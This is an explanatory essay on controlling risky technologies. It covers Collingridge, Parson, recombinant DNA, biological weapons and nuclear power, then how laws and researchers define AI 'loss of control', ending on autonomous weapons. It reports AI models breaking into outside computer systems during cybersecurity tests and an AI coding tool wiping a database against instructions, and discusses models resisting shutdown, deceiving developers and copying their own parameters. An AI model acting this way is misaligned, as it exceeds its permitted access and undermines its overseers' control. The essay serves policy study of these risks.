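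A defender of binding limits would agree, but say the ministry could ignore the citizens because no law required it to wait for them. A company can attend every meeting, explain itself fully and then carry on as before, so accountability needs some consequence for a bad explanation. Collingridge thought learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto, and a veto is a binding limit. The defender might add that trial and error is no use if the first error can't be undone.

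Genus and Stirling could reply that powerful organisations influence limits too, and that a limit can protect a mistake, as Kehoe's did. The two positions are compatible, because a limit can be binding even if outsiders have the right to see the evidence for it and demand a review. Whoever designs the review would still have to decide who counts as affected by a technology and how to give those people real influence, a problem that Genus and Stirling say Collingridge never solved. This is especially hard for frontier AI, which may affect almost everyone. Genus and Stirling also concede that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that need large and urgent changes, such as climate change.

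### Knowing about a risk and being able to act on it

Fatal air accidents have been getting rarer for decades, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, implies that societies can never control technology well. Parson (2016) tried to explain in *Social Control of Technological Risks* why some risks are much easier to manage than others.

Parson separates knowledge conditions (what the risks are, which activities cause them, and how) from control conditions (the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support that governments need to act). Collingridge expected control to get harder as knowledge improved, but Parson argues that both sets of conditions vary a great deal between cases. He describes three types of risk that countries have managed fairly well and three that they have found more difficult and contentious.

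| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Pollution from new factories or engines | Good | Adequate, but often late | Well |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited, improves with experience | Strong | Well |
| Possible catastrophe caused by research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very poor | Very strong | Well, or luckily |
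| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, acid rain, ozone depletion | Disputed at first | Weak at first, because use is already widespread | Slowly, with varying success |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Poor | Weak, because users are dispersed | With difficulty |
| Weakly defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Poor | Weak, because rules miss their target | With difficulty |

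Regulators can often control pollution from a new kind of factory even if they know little about the factory, because chemists understand the substances it emits. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but a small number of competent organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Whole industries already used chlorofluorocarbons when scientists discovered that these chemicals were destroying ozone. Governments gradually brought problems of this type under control, but this took longer and caused more conflict than controlling familiar kinds of pollution. Weakly defined technologies are those where a single name covers activities with very different risks. Legislators have tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, for example, but researchers easily got around the bans by changing their methods.

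Parson's description of AI as weakly defined is still accurate. "AI" includes spam filters as well as frontier models, and a rule for all of them would either burden harmless products or miss dangerous ones. Frontier development is easier to define because only a few companies do it, in very large data centres, which makes it more like nuclear power than nanotechnology. But nuclear engineers learnt a lot from running similar reactors for decades, whereas AI developers frequently replace their models, and only some of what they learn from one model applies to the next. Strict safety rules for AI also have powerful opponents.

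Different risks from the same model can also belong to different types. A data centre's power supply pollutes the air in familiar ways, and regulators know how to measure the pollution. A model that resists correction while its developer is still testing it poses a research risk, but AI companies don't depend on public grants as many biologists do. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends mostly on how people, companies and governments respond. A government could therefore be well placed to control one risk from AI development but have almost no power over another.

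For the harder types, Parson thinks governments may have to impose binding controls early, before they know exactly which controls they need, and sometimes restrict research itself. When he wrote, simple gene-editing kits were coming onto the market for about $200. If thousands of hobbyists could design microbes at home, he argued, governments would have to intervene earlier in research and innovation or hope for the best. Because early controls rely partly on guesswork, he would give technical agencies more authority to tighten, loosen or redirect them.

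This applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to the rules themselves. But it also gives more power to the kind of experts Collingridge distrusted, and Parson admits that it raises questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy. If a technical agency relied on an expert like Kehoe, its power to revise rules quickly would help only if outsiders could persuade it that the expert was wrong.

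### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but scientists appear to have complied.

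The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that took this approach. They prohibited some experiments, including deliberately releasing the new organisms into the environment, and scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

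The scientists restricted certain acts but did not try to suppress knowledge of how to join DNA. The restrictions were also easy to correct, because the NIH could revise its guidelines without a new law. Parson attributes success in controlling research risks largely to public funding and small, closely connected groups of researchers. He is less sure that the risk assessments deserve credit, because so little was known that they may have been closer to a ritual, and humanity may have been lucky.

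The Asilomar organisers concentrated the discussion on laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, obtained a temporary halt to the riskier experiments, and appointed a board of residents to review them. The board supported the research on condition that scientists took extra precautions, which the council made law in 1977. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law also applied to private companies.

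### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signing in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, making or storing germs and toxins as weapons. Whether the treaty allows an activity or material depends on its purpose. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The equipment for growing it looks much the same in either case, and the treaty did not create inspectors to check how countries use it.

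The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the ban had failed for 17 years to restrain one of the most powerful countries that had signed it.

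Soviet biological weapons are the best example of people breaking a strong norm because they think they can do it in secret, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), a summary of studies by the research group AI Impacts. The norm had some effect elsewhere. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) lists several biological weapons programmes among the technologies that states slowed, limited or abandoned.

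The treaty specifies who must refrain from what, but outsiders could not see whether the Soviet Union was complying, so they could not act in time. A ban on training AI for certain purposes could fail in the same way because, as Korzekwa notes, it may be hard to distinguish a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

### Civil nuclear power

Governments have restrained civil nuclear power to very different degrees by limiting the construction and operation of power stations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares several countries. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge building programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and France eventually got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed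 all its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

German opposition to nuclear power began with a protest against a plant at Wyhl and grew into a national movement that included the Green Party. No company started building a reactor in Germany after 1982. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power, and the last plants closed in April 2023.

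The United States never banned nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made safety rules so strict that building new plants became extremely expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors started after 1978, the country completed only two, both begun in 2013. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging because builders could have to tear out finished work. This fits Collingridge's warning about large units.

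Collingridge thought nuclear power was the worst case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success. Parson reports no projected radiation deaths among the public from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and close to zero from Fukushima, where the evacuation killed roughly 50 people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will probably kill around 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, air pollution from US coal power caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Parson still regards waste disposal and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as unresolved risks.

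Successfully restraining a technology can do more harm than good. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage. The reduced accident risk and savings on waste were worth $0.2 billion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the closures increased dependence on Russian fossil fuels and that limited access to nuclear power is now holding back AI.

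Support for restraint can also weaken when people want the technology for something new. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology firms, which need electricity for data centres, as major backers of a nuclear revival in the United States. It warns that local communities won't agree to new plants if they have to bear all the risks. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that weakening nuclear regulation to power AI increases the public's risk of radiation exposure without a clear benefit.

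### How much a list of cases can show

Maas set out to show that restraint is more common than people think. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas also lists long delays with more mundane causes. For example, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

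AI Impacts looked for cases in which people resisted a valuable technology because of ethical concerns or risks to others. Besides nuclear power, it studied geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to reduce global warming) and human challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). Korzekwa concluded that social norms can be very powerful, particularly when regulation enforces them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

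Scientists have more influence over a field while it is small. For years, geoengineering was taboo among climate scientists, and few would study it. After Paul Crutzen, a highly respected climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI researchers would find it much harder to maintain such a taboo, since many people have already built careers in the field.

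Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, but then costs began to rise in the United States and France. Korzekwa thinks regulation and public opposition slowed learning by reducing the number of plants and small experiments. Limits on using AI may not have the same effect, because a company might go on improving its models in private.

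Maas is cautious about AI for other reasons. States have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and produced nothing profitable along the way, or that a single institution controlled. By contrast, AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and they have many competitors.

It is difficult to say how often restraint succeeds because of how researchers choose their cases. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts searched for possible examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then selected promising ones. These cases can show that restraint is possible and how it works, but not how likely it is. Estimating a success rate would require a list of technologies that somebody had strong reasons to develop, chosen without regard to what happened to them. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate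 cases, but these are also cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and many still need further analysis.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget weapons that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when a government gave it up because of its risks. There is no obvious way to calculate whether this offsets the bias from selecting successes.

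Some supposed cases of restraint may have simpler explanations. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries were much worse than petrol for long journeys, which might have been enough to put buyers off. Korzekwa's main doubt about AI Impacts' own cases is whether anyone in particular was tempted to pursue the technology. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but it is hard to see who could collect the money. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much more of the value of what they build.

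Comparing the same technology in different countries avoids some of these problems. France, Germany and Italy could all build reactors, so differences in physics can't explain why France embraced nuclear power and the other two gave it up. Political decisions clearly mattered. But each country could decide only for itself, and Italy's ban did not make French reactors safer. Korzekwa notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so partial restraint still reduces it. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, partial restraint like that on nuclear power would not be enough.

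## How laws and bills define control and its loss

Several laws and bills mention human oversight or "loss of control", but they attach very different duties to these terms. Depending on the text, a company may have to build a system that people can stop, assess the risk of losing control of a model, or tell the authorities after something has gone wrong.

### Overseeing a system in use

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

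Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants. The seller must supply it in a form that allows the recruiter in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the ranking correctly
- ignore or reverse the ranking in any particular case
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

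The employer must give the job to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for the police and border authorities.

Article 14 is fairly clear about who must be able to do what, and an inspector can easily check whether a stop button exists and works. It is harder to check whether a recruiter stays alert to automation bias, and only experiments can show whether people can do so. The seller also only has to provide these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and people can disagree about what that requires.

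The Act's preamble goes a little further. Oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator, according to *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties of their own.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems like the recruiter's, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

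The delay came partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. They had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

When Article 14 applies, it gives people control of particular systems while they are in use. It doesn't let anyone stop a training run, and it doesn't affect which models a company decides to build.

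### Assessing the risk of losing control

The AI Act also requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to do so. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that the rules would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that every signatory must consider. One is loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The others are large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

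In this definition, "humans" could mean the developer, its customers or anyone at all. Because of the word "or", losing one of the three abilities seems to be enough, so a model that people can switch off at any time might still count if they can't reliably direct it. But nobody has been able to direct a large language model with complete reliability, and people can't lose an ability they never had. Whether they have lost control therefore depends largely on how much reliability is enough. The code leaves most of that decision to the companies, which write their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them.

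Signatories must make a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. These duties begin when the company reaches a certain stage, whether or not there is any sign of trouble. The chapter also names possible causes of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication, and AI that creates or improves other AI autonomously. Companies therefore have to assess recursive self-improvement, but the code sets no limit on how much of it they may do.

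Signatories must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The deadline depends on what the model helped to cause:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

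Loss of control is not on this list. If a model resisted shutdown for an hour but did no damage, the event would probably be only a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies include data on near misses in their reports on serious incidents, where relevant, but near misses have no reporting deadline of their own.

Following the code doesn't prove a company has obeyed the Act. According to the European Parliament note, only harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has formally recognised) create a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models.

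China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, also treats loss of control as a risk to prepare for. It describes future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The revised version made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions. The framework is guidance for developers, service providers and users, not a law, and it does not specify an event after which a company must stop or report.

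### Reporting a loss of control

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies, developers of frontier models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
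- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or do harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

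A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. So the law requires companies to plan for losing control and to report it if someone gets hurt, but doesn't directly require them to stay in control.

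SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the words, which could include cases the legislature may not have had in mind. If thieves copied a model and used it to attack a hospital, the developer would have lost control of it to the thieves, even if the model did exactly what they asked. The law deals with stolen models separately, which suggests that "loss of control" means something else, but the text isn't explicit about this.

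According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies therefore don't have to report every odd thing a model does, but the state may learn of a dangerous pattern of behaviour only after it has injured someone. Only the rule on deception clearly applies before any harm occurs.

New York's legislature took a broader approach in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version gave developers 72 hours to report that a model had acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, or that the technical or administrative controls on a model had critically failed. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not have to hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul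 signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Seven ways to lose control

The most detailed definition appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day SB 53 became law. The Senate sent it to a committee, and Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026.

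The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of these things:

1. It acts against its instructions or programming.
2. It departs from rules that its designers or operators have set.
3. It changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission.
4. It operates beyond the scope that people intended.
5. It pursues goals other than the intended ones.
6. It undermines oversight or attempts to shut it down.
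7. It is unpredictable in some other way that harms humanity.

Only the last item mentions harm. If a furniture shop's customer service chatbot helps someone with their homework, it has operated beyond its intended scope, which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The definition is almost as broad as the general one by Chin and colleagues, under which missing a train can be a loss of control.

The definition is also a poor fit for cases where designers and operators disagree. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write malicious software, and a business customer instructs it to write some. The model must either disobey the operator or break the designer's rule, and either would apparently count as a loss of control under the bill, although most people would say that a refusal shows the developer's control is working.

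But the bill wouldn't require companies to report any of this. It would make developers of very large models join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which could demand their code, training data and parameters. A company that stayed out could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These duties depend on the size of the model's training run, and the seven-part definition mainly determines what the department would look for. The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause the scenarios in the definition and other "adverse AI incidents". A broad definition does less damage here than it would in a reporting rule, though if a test counted homework help together with sabotage, the total wouldn't mean much.

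Another clause of the U.S. Senate bill comes closer to control of development. Under it, the department would draw up options, including nationalisation, for "preventing or managing the development of artificial superintelligence" if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The government could consider these options without anyone having to show that an AI system had escaped control.

### How researchers use the term

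Researchers had no agreed definition that legislators could have copied. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments, think tanks and academics and found three disagreements.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how capable an AI system must be. Some writers use the term only for AI that is more intelligent than people, or only for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which might be much less advanced. Definitions also differ in whether they refer to human control or human oversight, which Manheim and Homewood treat as separate.

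Definitions also differ on whether control must be hard to regain before it counts as lost. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the EU's code of practice has no such condition. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding tool that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They think the code's definition would cover this but the report's would not, since control was easy to regain. Both definitions came out of long consultations with many experts, so more consultation may not be enough to resolve the difference.

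Other industries don't have a ready-made definition either. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In nuclear safety, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. These industries also have little experience with a machine that might work against the people trying to control it.

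Stix and colleagues then studied what people mean when they describe loss of control in detail. They reviewed 130 works and collected passages that explained, step by step, how AI could lead to some outcome. They kept only outcomes that fit at least one of four official definitions, including those in the EU code and the Senate bill, which left 40 scenarios. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

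From these scenarios, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its cost is below about $1.4 billion, which is a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
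- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, and results in human extinction.

Separating small failures from large ones is a clear improvement on the Senate bill, which would treat them alike. But the numbers behind the categories are less informative than they look. Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on a chart with one axis for severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and another for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Both axes run from 0 to 100 in units that they call arbitrary. They calculated positions from the estimated cost in dollars:

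score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 million scores 41, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss ten times as large scores only about 7 points higher.

Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both axes because they had too little information to estimate persistence separately. Each scenario's severity and persistence scores are therefore equal. Readers can't use the chart to tell a severe but brief disaster from a mild but irreversible harm, and a regulator might want to treat these very differently. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, so none was a deviation, and the review provides little evidence about the small failures that regulators are likely to see first.

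A regulator couldn't use strict loss of control as a trigger for action, because nobody would be left to act. It could ask companies to estimate the risk beforehand, but then the rule would depend on their estimates. Bounded loss of control is a more realistic trigger, but by the time an official could confirm $1.4 billion in damage, the best time to intervene would probably have passed. The three degrees also exclude gradual disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues left out of their study because it is so uncertain.

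### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) addresses a similar problem with the term "artificial intelligence". It proposes requirements for legal definitions and concludes that existing definitions of AI fail the most important ones. According to the paper, a good definition includes the cases that need regulation and excludes those that don't. It is also precise enough to decide whether a given case is included, understandable to ordinary people, and usable by officials without enormous effort.

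How broad a definition of "loss of control" should be depends on what the law uses it for. The Senate bill's definition may be tolerable as a list of things to test for, but it would be much too broad as a reason to shut a company down. California's wording is probably too narrow to give early warning, though it may work for recording injuries. A legislature that copied a definition from a law with a different purpose could easily end up with one that is too broad or too narrow.

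The EU code depends on the imprecise word "reliably", and SB 53 offers no definition. Laws often contain vague words, which courts gradually make more exact. SB 53 also uses "control" in a second sense, again undefined, when it counts companies under common control as affiliates. Judges have decided many disputes about who controls a company, but they have far fewer cases to draw on about who controls an AI model, and a company may train several new models before a case about the first one reaches an appeal court.

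People may mean different things by "loss of control". One reader might imagine a chatbot that ignores an instruction, and another might imagine human extinction. A company and its opponent could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the company has ever lost control of a model.

Practicability may be the hardest requirement to meet. To decide whether a model "pursues goals that are different from those intended", in the Senate bill's words, an official would need to know the model's goals, and nobody can reliably read them from its parameters. An official can much more easily establish that a person has died or that a model has entered a particular computer. Definitions based on such facts are practicable, but many of them apply only after harm has occurred.

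Schuett recommended that lawmakers define the main sources of the risks they want to reduce instead of relying on the term "AI". These sources might be technical approaches, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as interacting physically with the world. The same method could work for control. A rule could name particular acts, such as a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer or switching off the software that monitors it. An engineer can check a log for these acts without deciding whether anyone has lost control in general.

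Such a list leaves out anything its drafters failed to foresee, so someone has to keep it up to date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether people outside the company can verify who is covered. These questions would also be worth asking about "loss of control", but the annual review does not cover that term.

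### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 illustrate the differences. Its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

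The table assumes that the incidents injured nobody and that staff could have stopped the models at any time.

| Text | Do the incidents count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No | It covers high-risk systems in use, and does not apply until December 2027 |
| EU code, loss of control | Probably | Staff could not reliably direct the models |
| EU code, serious incident | Yes, if the breaches were serious | Cyberattacks are on the list of events to report |
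| *International AI Safety Report* | No | There was a clear way to regain control |
| China's framework | Probably not | The models were not seeking power or resources for themselves |
| California's SB 53 | No | There was no injury, catastrophic damage or deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Probably | The failure of the test's safeguards suggested a greater risk of critical harm |
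| Senate bill | Yes | The models operated beyond their intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, as a deviation | The damage was presumably far below $1.4 billion |

The EU code's definition is the hardest to apply. Anthropic asked its models to break into computers, and they did. It had also given them false information about where they were, so someone could argue that the models followed directions and that the people directing them made the mistake. But a person hired to test a bank's locks would be expected to stop on noticing that the address was wrong. If the wiped database counts as a loss of control under the code, as Stix and colleagues think, these incidents probably do too.

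A company in Anthropic's position would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within the code's five-day deadline, whether the model had ignored its instructions or a criminal had ordered the attack. But deciding that people had also lost control might affect how the company assessed the risk of its next model.

In California, whether the developer must report such an incident depends heavily on luck. If one of the systems had belonged to a hospital and a patient had died as a result, the developer would have had to report the incident within 15 days, assuming that a court regarded it as a loss of control, even if the model had behaved exactly the same way. A model that hid its break-ins from Anthropic could also have caused a reportable incident without injuring anyone, because the exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and these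 were tests of hacking. Even without a report, the incidents are relevant to the risk assessments that SB 53 requires, because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

The Senate bill easily covers the incidents, but it would put them in the same category as the furniture shop's chatbot doing homework. An official told only that a company had recorded five loss-of-control scenarios would not know whether to call the company or do nothing.

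A narrower rule could avoid the argument about control by requiring developers to report any case in which a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission. This would cover all four incidents, and the affected organisations could help check compliance, since some of them would notice the break-in themselves. But it would not cover a model that sabotaged research inside its developer's own network, where it had permission to be.

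The same rule would also apply only after a break-in. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system can access and what it may do there, which is possible without first agreeing on a definition of loss of control. In Anthropic's tests, the models had been given internet access by mistake. Requiring a second person to confirm before each test that the computers were offline might have prevented the incidents, and an inspector could review the records of those checks.

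## Human control as the basis for rules on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats have met in Geneva to try to develop rules for autonomous weapons based on human control. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Human control should be easier to regulate for autonomous weapons than for AI development, because somebody launches a weapon at a particular time and place, and laws already limit whom armies may attack.

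Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over enemy territory for two hours and listen for air defence radars. When it picks up a signal on its list, it dives into the source and explodes. The commander chooses the area, the time and the list, but nobody approves the strike itself. Israel's Harpy drone has worked roughly like this since the 1990s.

### From a campaign phrase to a UN draft

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that second case, but the group did not say exactly how much control would be enough.

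In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of government experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group had to work by consensus and without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, wrote and repeatedly revised a draft. An early version extended to weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this broader scope as a way to close loopholes, and argued that states must not permit any weapon that lacks meaningful human control.

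The November 2024 version still contained such a ban. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, contains neither the ban nor the sentence about nominal input. It states instead that human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law. Launching the drone without enough control would have been an offence in itself under the earlier wording, but a government could now argue from the later draft that the launch was lawful as long as the attack broke no other rule, such as the ban on targeting civilians.

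But the December draft was quite specific about what control involves. It recommended that states:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
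- confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This draft would clearly cover the radar-hunting drone, which can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The draft makes no exception for weapons whose operator set the target list beforehand. An army could follow most of the recommendations, and an investigator with access to its records could check whether it had. But the draft does not specify the numbers, so it would not settle whether two hours is too long.

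### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful by adapting a theory of free will. In that theory, people are responsible for their actions if those actions respond to reasons in the right way. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes the two conditions for meaningful control that they arrived at.

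Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. The drone tracks radar signals. If the enemy has parked a radar beside a school, the commander has a strong reason not to attack, but the drone will dive anyway because the school doesn't change the signal. The drone therefore fails the condition by itself. But the condition applies to the people and the machine together, so the commander might meet it by sending the drone only over empty desert.

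The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, so that responsibility for its effects can be traced to someone. Suppose the commander knows the laws of war but not that the drone mistakes some weather radars for military ones. The engineer who compiled the signal list knows this, but doesn't know where the army will fly the drone or what the law requires there. Both have done their jobs, but neither understands enough to be held responsible for the strike. Training the commander properly could fix this without changing the drone.

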